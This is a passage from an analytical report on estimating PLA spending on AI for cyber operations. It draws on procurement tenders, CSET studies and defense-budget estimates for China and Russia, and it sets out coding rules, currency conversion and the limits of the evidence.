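Each price also needs a label for its type, because a tender may give a budget or a price cap, and only the award gives the agreed amount. A framework purchase works like a US parent contract, so its stated value may be a ceiling that the orders never reach. The prices in the July 2025 NUDT software notices are less uncertain, but the final cost may still differ from the award because the buyer can add or change some requirements during the project and measures the extra work by an agreed formula.

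Prices should stay in yuan, with a second column for dollars at the exchange rate of the award month, which is how McFaul and colleagues converted theirs. The yuan fell from about 6.3 to the dollar in early 2022 to about 7.3 in late 2023, so the dollar value of a one-million-yuan contract fell from about $159,000 to $137,000.

### One notice from start to finish

NUDT's *信息安全设备采购项目需求公示材料* (2025) is a September 2025 notice about information security equipment. Its title includes 需求 ("requirement"), so it belongs in the requests column, not the awards column.

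NUDT buys under its own name, but the end user is less clear because the tender describes deploying a management system in the "different networks" of unnamed users. The list includes three sets each of seven systems, such as tools that prevent data leaks, detect tampering with websites and keep security logs. The description mentions only one set of most of them, so NUDT probably wants a full set for each of three networks. It also wants six network sensors, five security tests, five emergency rehearsals and on-site staff for at least a year.

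The equipment is plainly for cyber defense, since it would monitor networks, protect data and raise alarms. The closest thing to AI is the "situational awareness" platform (态势感知), which gathers data from the sensors to give a picture of threats. Many products of this kind use machine learning, but others rely on fixed rules, and neither the project description nor the purchase list includes a definite AI term.

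The coder then searches the technical specifications for a machine learning requirement. If there is none, the coder leaves the notice out of the AI total. If the specification for the platform requires machine learning, the low amount is zero and the high amount is the price of the platforms and sensors. If the award has only a single price, the high amount is the price of the whole purchase.

The purchase list has quantities but no prices, so the coder next looks for an NUDT tender and award with the same items. Suppose a hypothetical award in November 2025 totaled 3 million yuan. At about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, the coder would enter $423,000, but use it as the high amount only if the specification mentioned AI. If the coder finds no award, the price remains unknown.

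### Access from outside China

The weapons portal restricted access from the start. In January 2015 it gave visitors, registered users and certified users different levels of access.

The full documents for electronic tenders are hard to get without bidding. NUDT's *电子投标注意事项* (January 2025) tells bidders to obtain a digital certificate and download the tender documents through the Military Procurement Network. A company's legal representative must bring an original identity card to the bid opening, and any other representative must also show proof of Chinese social insurance payments. These rules in effect limit bidding to companies established in China. In the July 2025 software notices, NUDT withheld the detailed development standards even from bidders, promising them only to the winner after it signed a confidentiality agreement.

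The PLA also removes details from the notices it makes public. In CSET's 2020 data, a string of up to four X's usually marks text that the PLA censored. Six or more X's mark text that CSET removed, such as a telephone number or a clue to where it got the data. Counting CSET's redactions as the PLA's would make the PLA look more secretive than it was.

By February 2026, when Probasco and colleagues published their study, the 2023 and 2024 requests were offline. A month later, QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a copy of an article in *The Diplomat*, warned that Beijing might restrict foreign access to procurement data, as it had already done with company registers, court records and academic databases. Because a block on foreign visitors, a broken server and a deleted page can look the same, an analyst who can't load a portal should record the date, the error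 and the country of the connection, then try again from elsewhere.

Commercial databases fill some of the gaps. Datenna, for example, advertises more than 850,000 PLA procurements. Buying a copy is faster than building an archive, and the copy may include notices that have since disappeared. But the buyer depends on how the seller collected and labeled the records, so it helps to ask which portals and months the data cover and whether each record includes the original Chinese page.

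### Could the notices be fake?

The PLA could plant a false tender to mislead foreign analysts, but planting many would harm its own procurement. Nearly 3,800 organizations bid for the AI contracts in the dataset from McFaul and colleagues. If many of the projects didn't exist, Chinese companies would waste money on bids, and the PLA would discourage the suppliers it wants to attract. Probasco and colleagues think the notices are so open partly because the PLA is looking for companies outside the traditional arms industry.

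The penalties for cheating also suggest that the competition is real. The research group Natto Thoughts found at least 21 enforcement actions over bidding misconduct between 2021 and 2026, six of them by the Cyberspace Force, according to SecurityWeek. TopSec, a large security company, received a lifetime ban from military sales in January 2026 after an investigation into collusion.

False claims by suppliers are a better documented problem. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Force's procurement department banned 100 Trust for one year for submitting false bidding materials. The company had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek. Those contracts may have been genuine even if the company exaggerated what it could deliver, so an award is evidence of what the PLA agreed to buy, but not that the product worked.

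A single fake notice would be easy to plant, and the most likely fake is a dramatic one that foreign journalists would quote. An analyst can check whether an award followed, whether the winner is a real company with relevant staff and products, and whether the same contact person also buys routine items such as printers. Natto Thoughts compared military notices with company disclosures and Chinese news reports, which is a stronger test because the PLA doesn't write all of those records. A striking notice that passes none of these checks should be left out of the total and listed separately as an unconfirmed purchase.

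## What Chinese tenders show about AI and cyber operations

The PLA's open procurement notices contain good evidence that it wants AI to protect its own networks. They contain much less about attacking foreign ones, and none of the main studies counts cyber purchases separately. Most of the evidence comes from CSET's studies of two collections of notices, one from 2020 and one from 2023 and 2024.

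### AI awards in 2020

Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 343 AI contracts, only 1.9 percent of the public awards from April through November 2020, and sorted them by use.

| Use | Awards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
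| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other | 41 | 12% |

The 29 contracts for information and electronic warfare cover cyber operations, but also radio jamming and software for tracking public opinion, and the study doesn't break the total down further. The clearest cyber example is from November 2020, when the Strategic Support Force hired the security company EverSec to supply a "cyber threat intelligent sensing and early warning platform". Other contracts were for inspecting computer terminals and for software that configures itself. All of these are defensive or have no stated purpose.

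AI awards with a listed price averaged $240,000. At that average, the 29 contracts would total about $7 million, and the cyber part would be smaller. But the PLA and its suppliers also posted more than 2,500 classified awards in those eight months. If 1 percent of those were for AI cyber work, they would add about 25 contracts to the 29, almost doubling the category.

CSET compared US and Chinese purchases using only 119 Chinese contracts from the same eight months. These contracts went to 102 vendors, and universities won 14 percent of them, compared with 3 percent in the United States. CSET concluded that the two militaries gave "comparable levels of attention" to similar uses of AI, above all vehicles and surveillance. The two governments publish different parts of what they buy, so the study's 300 US contracts don't show that the United States bought two and a half times as much AI as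 China.

### How CSET arrived at $1.6 billion

CSET's best-known estimate from the 2020 data is that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. China publishes no such total, so Fedasiuk and colleagues calculated it from budget and procurement data. The official defense budget for 2021 was $209 billion. Equipment took just over 41 percent of the budget in 2017, the last year with detailed figures, and the same share of the 2021 budget is about $86 billion. AI made up 1.9 percent of public awards, and 1.9 percent of $86 billion is about $1.6 billion.

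The last step of the calculation is the weak one, because 1.9 percent is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of the money spent. A $1,300 alarm counts as much as a completed combat drone. If the average AI contract was worth less than the average equipment contract, AI's share of the money was below 1.9 percent. The researchers call their $1.6 billion estimate a floor because it leaves out most research and the most expensive secret projects. It does leave those out, but that doesn't make it a true minimum, since it could be too high for the purchases it covers.

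The result also depends on which buyers' contracts are used to calculate the AI share. About 5 percent of public equipment contracts from the PLA's five main service branches were for AI. Using that share instead of 1.9 percent would give $4.3 billion.

The 205 AI awards with prices add up to about $49 million. If the other 138 had the same average price, the total would be about $82 million for eight months, or $123 million a year. The published estimate is 13 times that annual figure. Secret and unposted purchases could account for the difference, but so could an error in the method.

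Fedasiuk and colleagues compared their floor with an earlier CSET ceiling of $2.7 billion and concluded that annual spending was in the low billions of dollars. However, the ceiling was for defense-related AI research in 2018 and the floor was for equipment, so the two figures are not the ends of one range.

Applying the 8 percent share for information and electronic warfare to the $1.6 billion gives $135 million. This is close to the $138 million that Cyber Command requested for its AI project for 2027, but only by coincidence. The Chinese figure includes jamming and propaganda software, covers a period six years earlier, and is calculated by twice treating a share of contracts as a share of spending.

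### Who won AI contracts in 2023 and 2024

McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 award notices from January 2023 through December 2024. They counted any purchase that might support AI or autonomous systems, including drones, virtual reality, specialized chips and data collection. This criterion is far broader than one that requires AI to perform a cyber task.

The 2,090 awards with prices total $535.5 million, an average of $256,000. This average is close to the 2020 average, even though the researchers selected awards differently. Over two years, the total is about $268 million a year, one-sixth of CSET's earlier estimate for all military AI.

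AI purchases grew from 2023 to 2024, mostly through more small contracts. The number of awards made from May through December rose from 1,039 to 1,249. The study reports this as a 16 percent increase, but its counts work out to 20 percent. The total value of these awards rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million.

In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract, and 338 won two or more. The researchers looked up the owners of the repeat winners and credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations, which reduced 439 names to the 338 organizations in the table.

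| Kind of supplier | Organizations | Value of priced awards | Average priced award |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

"Nontraditional vendors" are companies that don't describe themselves as state-owned. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies received 63 percent of the money in the table. Which group looks dominant therefore depends on whether an analyst counts contracts or money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, more than any other organization. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, was second with 90.

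Private companies were 61 percent of the suppliers in the 2020 data, and nontraditional vendors were 72 percent of the repeat winners in 2023 and 2024. These figures aren't good evidence that the private share grew, because the later one leaves out the 1,222 organizations that won only once and depends on what companies disclose about themselves. McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the nontraditional vendors have hidden or informal ties to the state.

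The study is a poor source on cyber purchases. Its keyword lists include "anomaly detection" and "malicious sample", but no general term for cybersecurity, network attack or software flaws. A cyber contract could still qualify through a word such as "algorithm", so the 2,857 awards probably include some, but nobody has published how many. Most of the contracts the study describes are for drones, data processing and decision support.

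The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for an "Intelligent Speech Processing and Translation System". An intelligence unit could use such a system on intercepted calls. But the title does not mention a cyber task, so the coding rule excludes the contract, as it excluded the NSA's language research in the 2013 budget.

### What the PLA asked for in cyber operations

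Requests are more useful than awards for learning what kinds of cyber work the PLA wants, because requests describe the product. Probasco and colleagues used the same method to select more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, and read a large subset by hand.

They chose not to count requests by task. Some notices had too little detail to classify and others covered several tasks, so they thought a count could mislead readers. They say only that they found "a number of" cyber requests, so any published figure for cyber notices in this collection must come from someone else's classification.

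The comparison with other fields is just as imprecise. The researchers describe a persistent focus on detecting ships and submarines, and frequent requests for facial recognition and vehicle detection, but few requests for tracking objects in space. Their wording, rather than any measurement, suggests that cyber work falls somewhere in between.

Much of the cyber work was routine protection of the PLA's own networks. Units wanted systems that would detect and block intrusions, help staff spot unusual traffic, find hidden backdoors and respond automatically to newly discovered weaknesses. In these examples, vulnerability work appears as defense, and no unit openly sought unknown flaws in foreign software.

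Other requests were for monitoring people. One unit wanted to score personnel by the dangerous websites they had registered on, and several wanted to detect attempts to reach foreign websites. It was often unclear whether the people monitored were soldiers or civilians. If they were soldiers, the purpose was probably to catch leaks and security risks, and an analyst could record the request as defense.

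Under the heading of cyber offense and defense, Probasco and colleagues describe four requests individually.

| What the PLA asked for | Likely purpose | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A platform to find, mislead and trace intruders | Defense | Tracing intruders may involve foreign networks |
| AI to test the strength of encryption | Unknown | The buyer could test its own codes or study foreign ones |
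| Tests of encryption against quantum computers | Defense | The description doesn't establish that AI does the testing |
| A measurement system for quantum software | Unknown | The link to a cyber task is indirect |

The encryption request is the best hint of espionage. It apparently referred to MISTY1, a standard the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. The researchers suggest that the PLA may want to read old encrypted material it has collected. That is plausible, but a buyer could also include an old standard to compare it with newer ones.

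The researchers conclude from the notices that the capabilities the PLA wants include offensive cyber operations. Their published examples support this less well than they support the claims about defense. None of the examples is plainly a tool for breaking into a foreign network, and readers can't check the withheld documents for stronger ones.

Many of the cyber requests don't clearly involve AI either, so they would count as zero at the low end of an estimate.

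### Influence operations

The notices are much more explicit about influence operations, which the PLA includes in the "cognitive domain". One unit asked for a system that would collect video, sound, images and text in at least ten languages and use them to produce deepfakes, which are convincing artificial recordings of people. Another asked for four models to detect deepfakes and three sets of test data.

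Other units wanted a language model to analyze the online behavior of target audiences and a platform to model how messages spread through social networks. Some requests were for domestic use, including portable deepfake equipment for Tibet.

Influence operations can run over the internet without anyone breaking into a network or defending one, so the coding rule excludes most of this work from AI cyber operations. One borderline request was for simulating how people can be tricked into revealing sensitive information. Intruders often use such tricks, but Probasco and colleagues grouped the request with influence operations. An analyst should record influence work in a separate column so that a choice about definitions doesn't look like a change in cyber spending.

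### DeepSeek and foreign security products

The 2023 and 2024 notices largely predate the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek, a family of language models from a Chinese company. Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of notices over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Their article, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, was written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. According to Taipei Times (2025), Cheung had analyzed several hundred tenders from the PLA's procurement network.

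Reuters found fewer tenders, about a dozen in 2025 from organizations affiliated with the PLA, according to Taiwan News. It had received the Jamestown article early but couldn't verify all of the tenders in it. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters also couldn't confirm Cheung's finding that the PLA was making more use of contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware.

Neither figure is a count of cyber tools. The projects Taiwan News highlighted from the Reuters story were robot dogs and drone swarms. Because a cyber unit could use DeepSeek to write or check code and an office could use it to draft reports, the model's name alone doesn't identify the task. DeepSeek is a definite AI term under the coding rule, but the notice must also specify a cyber task to qualify.

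The Jamestown article also reports around 25,000 notices a day on the procurement platform. At that rate, the platform would post 850,000 notices, the number of PLA records Datenna has collected since 2020, in only 34 days. The daily figure may include other kinds of listings or may be wrong, so it is too doubtful to use for calculating DeepSeek's share of PLA purchases.

CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports requests over three years for models from several Chinese companies besides DeepSeek, including Alibaba and iFlytek. The brief argues for restricting China's access to US computing power, and the requests support its point that the PLA wants commercial language models. They don't show how many of the models are for cyber units.

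Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes that the PLA has probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, based on procurement records, patents, military research and suppliers' claims. Such work can include summarizing publicly available documents, so it doesn't necessarily involve espionage inside foreign networks.

A 2026 Recorded Future review of six years of PLA purchasing records found repeated attempts to buy foreign antivirus software and Cisco network equipment through front organizations, according to AI Directory's *Report PLA sought restricted US cybersecurity network gear*. This fits the company's earlier finding that Unit 61419 sought foreign antivirus products, probably to test malware or look for flaws.

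A pattern over six years is stronger evidence than a few tenders from one unit. But Cisco equipment also runs ordinary office networks, and trying to buy something doesn't prove the buyer got it. The summary doesn't connect these products to AI, so they belong in a list of possible preparations for espionage or attack, separate from any count of AI cyber operations.

### Why attack tools are scarce in the notices

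The PLA may want fewer attack tools than defensive ones, because every unit has a network to protect and relatively few break into foreign networks. Some of the imbalance in tenders would exist even if China published every tender.

Secrecy is probably the larger reason. Probasco and colleagues point to the intrusions known as Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon as signs that China already has advanced cyber capabilities. Salt Typhoon involved US telecommunications companies, and Volt Typhoon involved critical infrastructure. China clearly breaks into foreign networks, and the tools have to come from somewhere, yet the open notices barely mention them. (The two campaigns are not evidence that the intruders used AI, or that the PLA bought the tools.)

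But the PLA doesn't keep all sensitive subjects equally secret. It openly asked for deepfakes and for software to track satellites. One possible explanation is that a satellite's owner can do little after learning that China wants to track it, while a notice requesting an intrusion tool could reveal a flaw that the network's owner would repair before the tool was built.

Some attack tools may never go to tender, because a cyber unit can write its own software, ask a military university to develop it, or buy directly from a supplier it trusts. Published notices may also use neutral descriptions, since a tool that finds software flaws can be used for attack or defense.

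Finding few public contracts for a capability may not mean that the PLA is spending little on it. In 2020, only 15 of the 343 AI awards were for command and control, although PLA strategists considered it very important, and Fedasiuk and colleagues suspected that the main projects were secret. Probasco and colleagues found many examples of AI to help commanders make decisions in the requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA may have become more interested or more open, or requests may contain more detail than awards. Any of these could also affect how much AI for cyber attack appears in the records.

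### Civilian intelligence is missing

None of these studies reports the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, as a buyer, mainly because they focus on military purchasing. CSET's collections consist of notices from the PLA and state arms companies.

"Public security" in the Jamestown title refers to the police, who belong to a different ministry. In one request from the 2023 and 2024 collection, the PLA asked for visitor terminals that could exchange data with the police network. This connects computer systems, but it is not a purchase by an intelligence agency.

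The ministry's absence from the data is therefore not evidence that it spends little on AI. It may also hire some of the same companies as the PLA. An analyst who uses PLA tenders to measure all Chinese cyber operations will leave out this intelligence service.

### From a request to a working system

A request for a product or a contract award does not show that the product worked. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how the systems performed in tests or operations, and they say that measuring adoption was beyond the scope of their study.

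The supplier can help show what the military actually bought. In 2020, the Strategic Support Force's Information Engineering University bought an "internet public opinion AI clustering system" from Zhengzhou Meicheng, an electronics wholesaler. The company's related products were processors from another manufacturer, priced between $6,000 and $56,000, so the university may have received standard equipment under a name that overstated what it did.

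EverSec, which won the contract for the early warning platform, supports China's national computer emergency response center and claims that customers in every mainland province use its products. It was much more likely to deliver a working system. But the award doesn't show how well the platform detected threats or how much of it relied on AI.

Many requests from 2023 and 2024 had deadlines of only three to six months. That may be enough time to adapt an existing product, but it is short for developing and testing a new one. The researchers think many of the purchases were experiments and that the PLA expected little from each. If they are right, a large number of notices is evidence of wide interest, and many of the projects probably ended as prototypes.

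Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests gives 32 percent, but this isn't the PLA's success rate because the researchers didn't match individual requests to awards. One purchase can also lead to several requests, a single-source purchase may have no open request, and some awards from early 2023 are missing.

Later records are better evidence of a working system. A unit that pays to maintain or expand a platform has probably installed it. A research paper in which the unit reports test results is also useful, although the unit has reasons to present its work favorably. For cyber tools, the strongest evidence would be traces of the same software in a real intrusion or on a defended network, but none of these studies connects a tender to such traces.

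### How independent the studies are

| Study | Records and period | Selection rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | 18,354 public awards, April–November 2020 | 14 keywords, then reading by hand | 343 AI awards |
| CSET comparison | PLA records, April–November 2020 | AI in seven fields | 119 AI contracts |
| McFaul and colleagues | PLA awards, 2023–2024 | Keywords and a language model | 2,857 AI awards |
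| Probasco and colleagues | PLA requests, 2023–2024 | Keywords and a language model | More than 9,000 AI requests |
| Cheung and Lau | Several hundred tenders, six months | Tools based on DeepSeek | Dozens of notices |
| Recorded Future's 2026 review | PLA records, six years | Published summary gives no rule | Repeated attempts to buy foreign products |
| Datenna | 850,000 PLA records since 2020 | Two words for "smart" in titles | 1,617 tenders |

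The studies agree that the PLA is trying AI in many fields, and those that report prices or suppliers agree that it uses small contracts with many companies. The evidence on contract size is fairly strong, because CSET found almost the same average in two collections from different years. The agreement on cyber defense is weaker, because four of the seven studies come from CSET, and the two on 2023 and 2024 choose notices by the same method and share two of their three authors.

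Press coverage can make the evidence look more extensive than it is. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists cyber defense among the PLA's uses of AI, but it summarizes a magazine article by the three researchers who wrote the study of requests. The newspaper reports on DeepSeek all draw on one Reuters story, which relied partly on the Jamestown article. Reuters also reviewed notices and patents itself, so its count is a partial check on the Jamestown article.

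Separate teams have found few attack tools in the PLA's procurement notices, but they all depend on what the PLA chooses to post. If it hides such tools from one team, it probably hides them from the others too, so their agreement is weak evidence about what the PLA owns.

Selection rules also produce very different shares from similar records. Datenna's 1,617 tenders are 0.2 percent of its collection, while the 343 awards in the 2020 study are 1.9 percent of that study's records. Datenna searched titles for two words and divided by records of every kind, but CSET used 14 terms and divided by public awards alone, so the tenfold difference doesn't mean that the PLA's interest in AI fell sharply.

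### Why the samples give no total

To estimate total spending from visible awards, an analyst has to know their coverage, the share of actual spending that the records include. The priced awards from 2023 and 2024 average $268 million a year. Actual spending would be $536 million a year if coverage were 50 percent, and $5.4 billion if it were 5 percent. No study has measured the coverage, and McFaul and colleagues warn that their data may not represent the PLA's AI purchases as a whole.

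The tender studies give no separate spending figure for cyber operations from which to start an estimate. The 2020 study combines them with jamming and propaganda, and the later ones have no cyber count. Tenders also leave out the pay of the PLA's own hackers and the cost of tools they write themselves.

Adding up the awards may also count some money twice, because state arms companies appear in the 2020 data as both buyers and suppliers. The largest buyer of AI was a state-owned space company, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, with 82 of the 343 contracts. If the PLA pays such a company for a system and the company pays a software firm for part of it, the total includes the software twice.

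With CSET's released data, an analyst can recode the 29 contracts for information and electronic warfare and the 41 marked "other", then add up the prices of those in which AI performs a cyber task. The total would cover only the visible part of eight months of public purchases in 2020, so it would not be an estimate of what China spends on AI cyber operations now.

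## Estimating from national totals in China and Russia

Chinese tenders give no national total. A top-down estimate starts instead with a government's published defense budget. The analyst adds military spending that the budget leaves out, converts the sum into dollars, and multiplies it by an assumed share for cyber operations and another for AI.

Outside experts have argued over the first three steps for more than twenty years, and their totals for China still differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. The two shares in the last step affect the estimate of AI cyber operations even more, and neither China nor Russia publishes them.

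### What China publishes

China's defense budget for 2026 is 1.9096 trillion yuan ($276.8 billion), 7 percent more than in 2025, according to Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026). The government sometimes sends the United Nations a breakdown by personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the Washington research group CSIS, lists these reports for only eight years since 2006. Equipment was 42.4 percent of the total in the latest report, which covers 2024.

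The breakdown doesn't help isolate cyber spending, because a cyber unit's salaries would fall under personnel, its courses under training and its servers under equipment.

Even the growth rate of China's defense budget depends on the currency used to measure it. The 2024 budget was 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion at that year's exchange rate. By 2026 it had grown 14 percent in yuan but 19 percent in dollars, because the yuan had risen against the dollar.

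### Adding what the budget leaves out

According to CSIS, China's official defense budget omits some military research, parts of the space program and the operating costs of provincial bases. It also omits the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force with a central budget of 178.8 billion yuan ($25.1 billion) in 2025. But it includes disaster relief and offices for retired senior officers, which many countries fund outside their defense budgets, so an analyst who only adds the missing items will slightly overestimate spending.

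The two most cited estimates come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a university laboratory that does defense research, reviewed their methods. Both institutes start with the official budget and add spending they assume it omits. The estimates are weak on military research because analysts mostly calculate it by multiplying a known figure by an assumed factor.

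SIPRI (2026) puts China's spending for 2025 at $336 billion, and CSIS gives the IISS figure as $341 billion. The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress on China's military put real spending at 32 to 63 percent above the official budget. A year earlier the range was 40 to 90 percent, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China's Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think*. On a budget of $232 billion, lowering the upper limit from 90 to 63 percent removes $63 billion from the highest estimate, three times what the Pentagon requested for all its cyberspace activities in 2027.

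Two other estimates also adjust for lower prices in China. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative research group in Washington, put China's defense spending at $711 billion for 2022. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) puts it at $471 billion for 2024 and argues that figures near $700 billion are badly wrong.

| Estimate | Year | Total | Above the official budget |
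|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | 2025 | $336 billion | 36% |
| IISS | 2025 | $341 billion | 38% |
| Pentagon range, applied to the 2025 budget | 2025 | $325–402 billion | 32–63% |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | $471 billion | 103% |
| AEI | 2022 | $711 billion | 210% |

Much of the disagreement is about currency conversion. At market exchange rates, the total from Fravel and colleagues is $333 billion, which is 43 percent above the official budget and well within the Pentagon's range.

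### How AEI reached $711 billion

In *China's Hidden Military Spending*, Eaglen explains that AEI starts with China's official figure of $229 billion for 2022 and divides it in the proportions that China reported to the United Nations for 2020. AEI then raises each part to reflect what the same purchases would cost at US prices.

| Part of the 2022 budget | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
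| Personnel | $68 billion | $293 billion |
| Training and maintenance | $76 billion | $121 billion |
| Equipment | $85 billion | $135 billion |
| Total | $229 billion | $549 billion |

The remaining $162 billion is spending outside the official budget. It includes $45 billion for the People's Armed Police, $45.8 billion for military research, about $21 billion for space and $2.1 billion for the coast guard. The research figure is based on an older finding that roughly half of the central government's research money went to unnamed agencies.

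AEI's total is $482 billion above the official budget, and price adjustments account for $320 billion, or two-thirds, of the difference. The adjustment to soldiers' pay alone adds $225 billion. An analyst who estimated cyber spending as 1 percent of AEI's total would get $7.1 billion, and almost a third of that would come from the adjustment to soldiers' pay.

### The case against $700 billion

Fravel and colleagues have two main objections. The first is that high estimates count items in China's total that they leave out of the US total. If China's total includes its coast guard, armed police and military pensions, the US total should include the US Coast Guard, veterans' benefits and perhaps the rest of homeland security. That brings comparable US spending to about $1.3 trillion, and China's $471 billion is 36 percent of it. AEI compared its $711 billion estimate for China with a Pentagon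 budget of $742 billion and got 96 percent.

This is a strong objection to the comparison between the two countries. But it doesn't reduce China's own total, so it matters little to someone estimating what China spends on hacking.

The other objection does affect the total. Some high estimates use a special exchange rate for soldiers' pay, which is low in China, and a general one for weapons, which may not be cheap there. Fravel and colleagues compared actual salaries. A US Army sergeant with up to two years in that rank earned about $2,730 a month, while a Chinese soldier of equivalent rank earned about 7,300 yuan, or $1,014 at the market rate. The US salary was 2.7 times as high, but AEI multiplied China's personnel budget by 4.3.

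Using 2.7 for personnel would lower AEI's total by about $110 billion. World Bank prices for 2021 suggest that a yuan bought only 65 percent as much machinery and equipment in China as the market rate implied. Applying that ratio to AEI's equipment budget would remove another $80 billion and leave a total of about $520 billion. This test is rough, since one rank doesn't represent a whole army. Still, these two changes alone would bring AEI's total fairly close to the critics' figure.

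Eaglen does not answer these critics directly in her article. She concedes that purchasing-power rates come from the general economy, not the defense industry, but maintains that research has shown they work for military personnel and hardware. AEI repeats elsewhere that China spends up to three times what it reports.

Both sides use China's weapons to check estimates of its spending. Eaglen doubts that an official budget of $236 billion could pay for the world's largest army, its largest navy by number of ships and at least 3,000 aircraft. Fravel and colleagues reply to estimates of this kind that China has fewer modern fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than $700 billion a year would buy. Both arguments are reasonable, and together they support a figure between the official budget and AEI's. The same check isn't available for cyber operations, because no one can count China's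 intrusion tools from satellite photographs.

### Engineers' pay and imported chips

A market exchange rate is the number of yuan it takes to buy a dollar at a bank. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the rate at which the same goods would cost the same in both countries. At a rate with fewer yuan per dollar, the same amount of yuan converts to more dollars.

China's official budget of 1.67 trillion yuan was $232 billion at the 2024 market rate of about 7.2 yuan per dollar, and $398 billion at the World Bank's economy-wide PPP rate from 2017, 4.2 yuan per dollar. Fravel and colleagues used separate rates for pay, operations and equipment and got $321 billion. They kept the additional military research outside the budget at the market rate, so it stayed at $34.8 billion, while the adjustment raised pensions and family support from $37.1 billion to $79.2 billion.

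Later in 2024 the same three researchers repeated the calculation with newer prices in War on the Rocks' *China's Defense Spending* (2024), and the total rose only slightly, to $474 billion. The new PPP rates were 3.99 yuan per dollar for the whole economy and 9.9 for machinery and equipment, compared with a market rate of 6.45 in 2021. The machinery rate looks odd for a country that exports so many cheap goods. The researchers attribute it to Chinese factories' dependence on imported machines and components, and to tariffs, sanctions and the cost of learning to use new technology.

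An AI hacking program uses both cheap labor and expensive hardware. Suppose a Chinese unit spends 100 million yuan on imported chips and engineers' pay. The chips have an international price, so the market exchange rate is appropriate for converting their cost to dollars. The sergeants' rate of 2.7 yuan per dollar can serve as a stand-in for converting the engineers' pay.

| How the unit divides its money | Market rate (7.2) | Economy-wide PPP (3.99) | A separate rate for each part |
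|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chips, 20% pay | $13.9 million | $25.1 million | $18.5 million |
| 20% chips, 80% pay | $13.9 million | $25.1 million | $32.4 million |

Neither rate suits both units. For the unit that mostly buys chips, the PPP rate overstates how much imported hardware its yuan could buy. Even that rate gives too low a total for the unit that mostly pays engineers.

The separate rates are uncertain too. Skilled AI engineers can often work for foreign or private employers, so their pay may differ less between the two countries than sergeants' pay does. If pay is converted at 5 yuan per dollar, the second unit's total falls from $32.4 million to $18.8 million. Export controls could also lower the value of the chip purchases. If the first unit had to pay double the US price, its 80 million yuan would buy chips worth $5.6 million in the United States.

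The market exchange rate is the safest choice for converting money that a buyer actually paid, as with tender prices. A PPP figure belongs in a separate column because it estimates what the same work would cost in the United States.

The choice of conversion rate can decide which country seems to spend more. On December 4, 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* described a consultancy's estimate that China spent $158 billion on defense procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. China's reported equipment share for that year comes to about 708 billion yuan, which is $72 billion at the machinery rate, $98 billion at the market rate and $177 billion at the economy-wide PPP rate. Purchases outside the official budget would raise all three figures. Before repeating the consultancy's comparison, an analyst needs to know which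 rate it used and which purchases it counted.

### From military spending to AI

In 2019, CSET made an early attempt to estimate AI spending from national totals, looking at what the Chinese government had spent on AI research in 2018. It estimated that defense accounted for at most $2.7 billion. The estimate is out of date because it predates the spread of large language models and the PLA's use of DeepSeek, but anyone who repeats the exercise still has to guess both the size of the military research budget and AI's share of it.

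In newer estimates, Fravel and colleagues put military research outside the official budget at $34.8 billion for 2024, and AEI put it at $45.8 billion for 2022, about a third higher. Multiplying the lower figure by an assumed AI share of 1 percent gives about $350 million, and multiplying the higher one by 10 percent gives $4.6 billion. Most of that range comes from the tenfold difference in the assumed AI share.

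An analyst could update CSET's later estimate of $1.6 billion a year with the 2026 budget and the 2024 equipment share, which together give about $117 billion for equipment. Multiplying by the same 1.9 percent AI share gives $2.2 billion. The estimate rises by more than a third only because China's defense budget grew and a slightly larger part of it went to equipment. The AI share still comes from contracts signed in 2020, so the higher figure includes no new information about AI spending.

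### Russia's secret share

Russia publishes its total federal budget but hides many of the lines, so an analyst can calculate the secret part by subtraction. Korsunskaya and Bryanski did this for Reuters with the draft 2025 budget. The government planned to spend 41.5 trillion roubles but assigned only 28.4 trillion to named purposes. The other 13.1 trillion, or 32 percent, was secret, and so was 85 percent of the money for national defense.

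The Gaidar Institute, a Russian economic research organization, calculated the share using actual government spending. *War Spending Pushes Russia’s Classified Budget Outlays to Post-Soviet High, Study Finds* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports the results. *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026* (Kluge, 2026) gives the latest figure.

| Period | Secret share of federal spending |
|---|---|
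| 2016 | 21.7% |
| 2021 | 15.1% |
| 2023 | 22.6% |
| 2024 | 24.9% |
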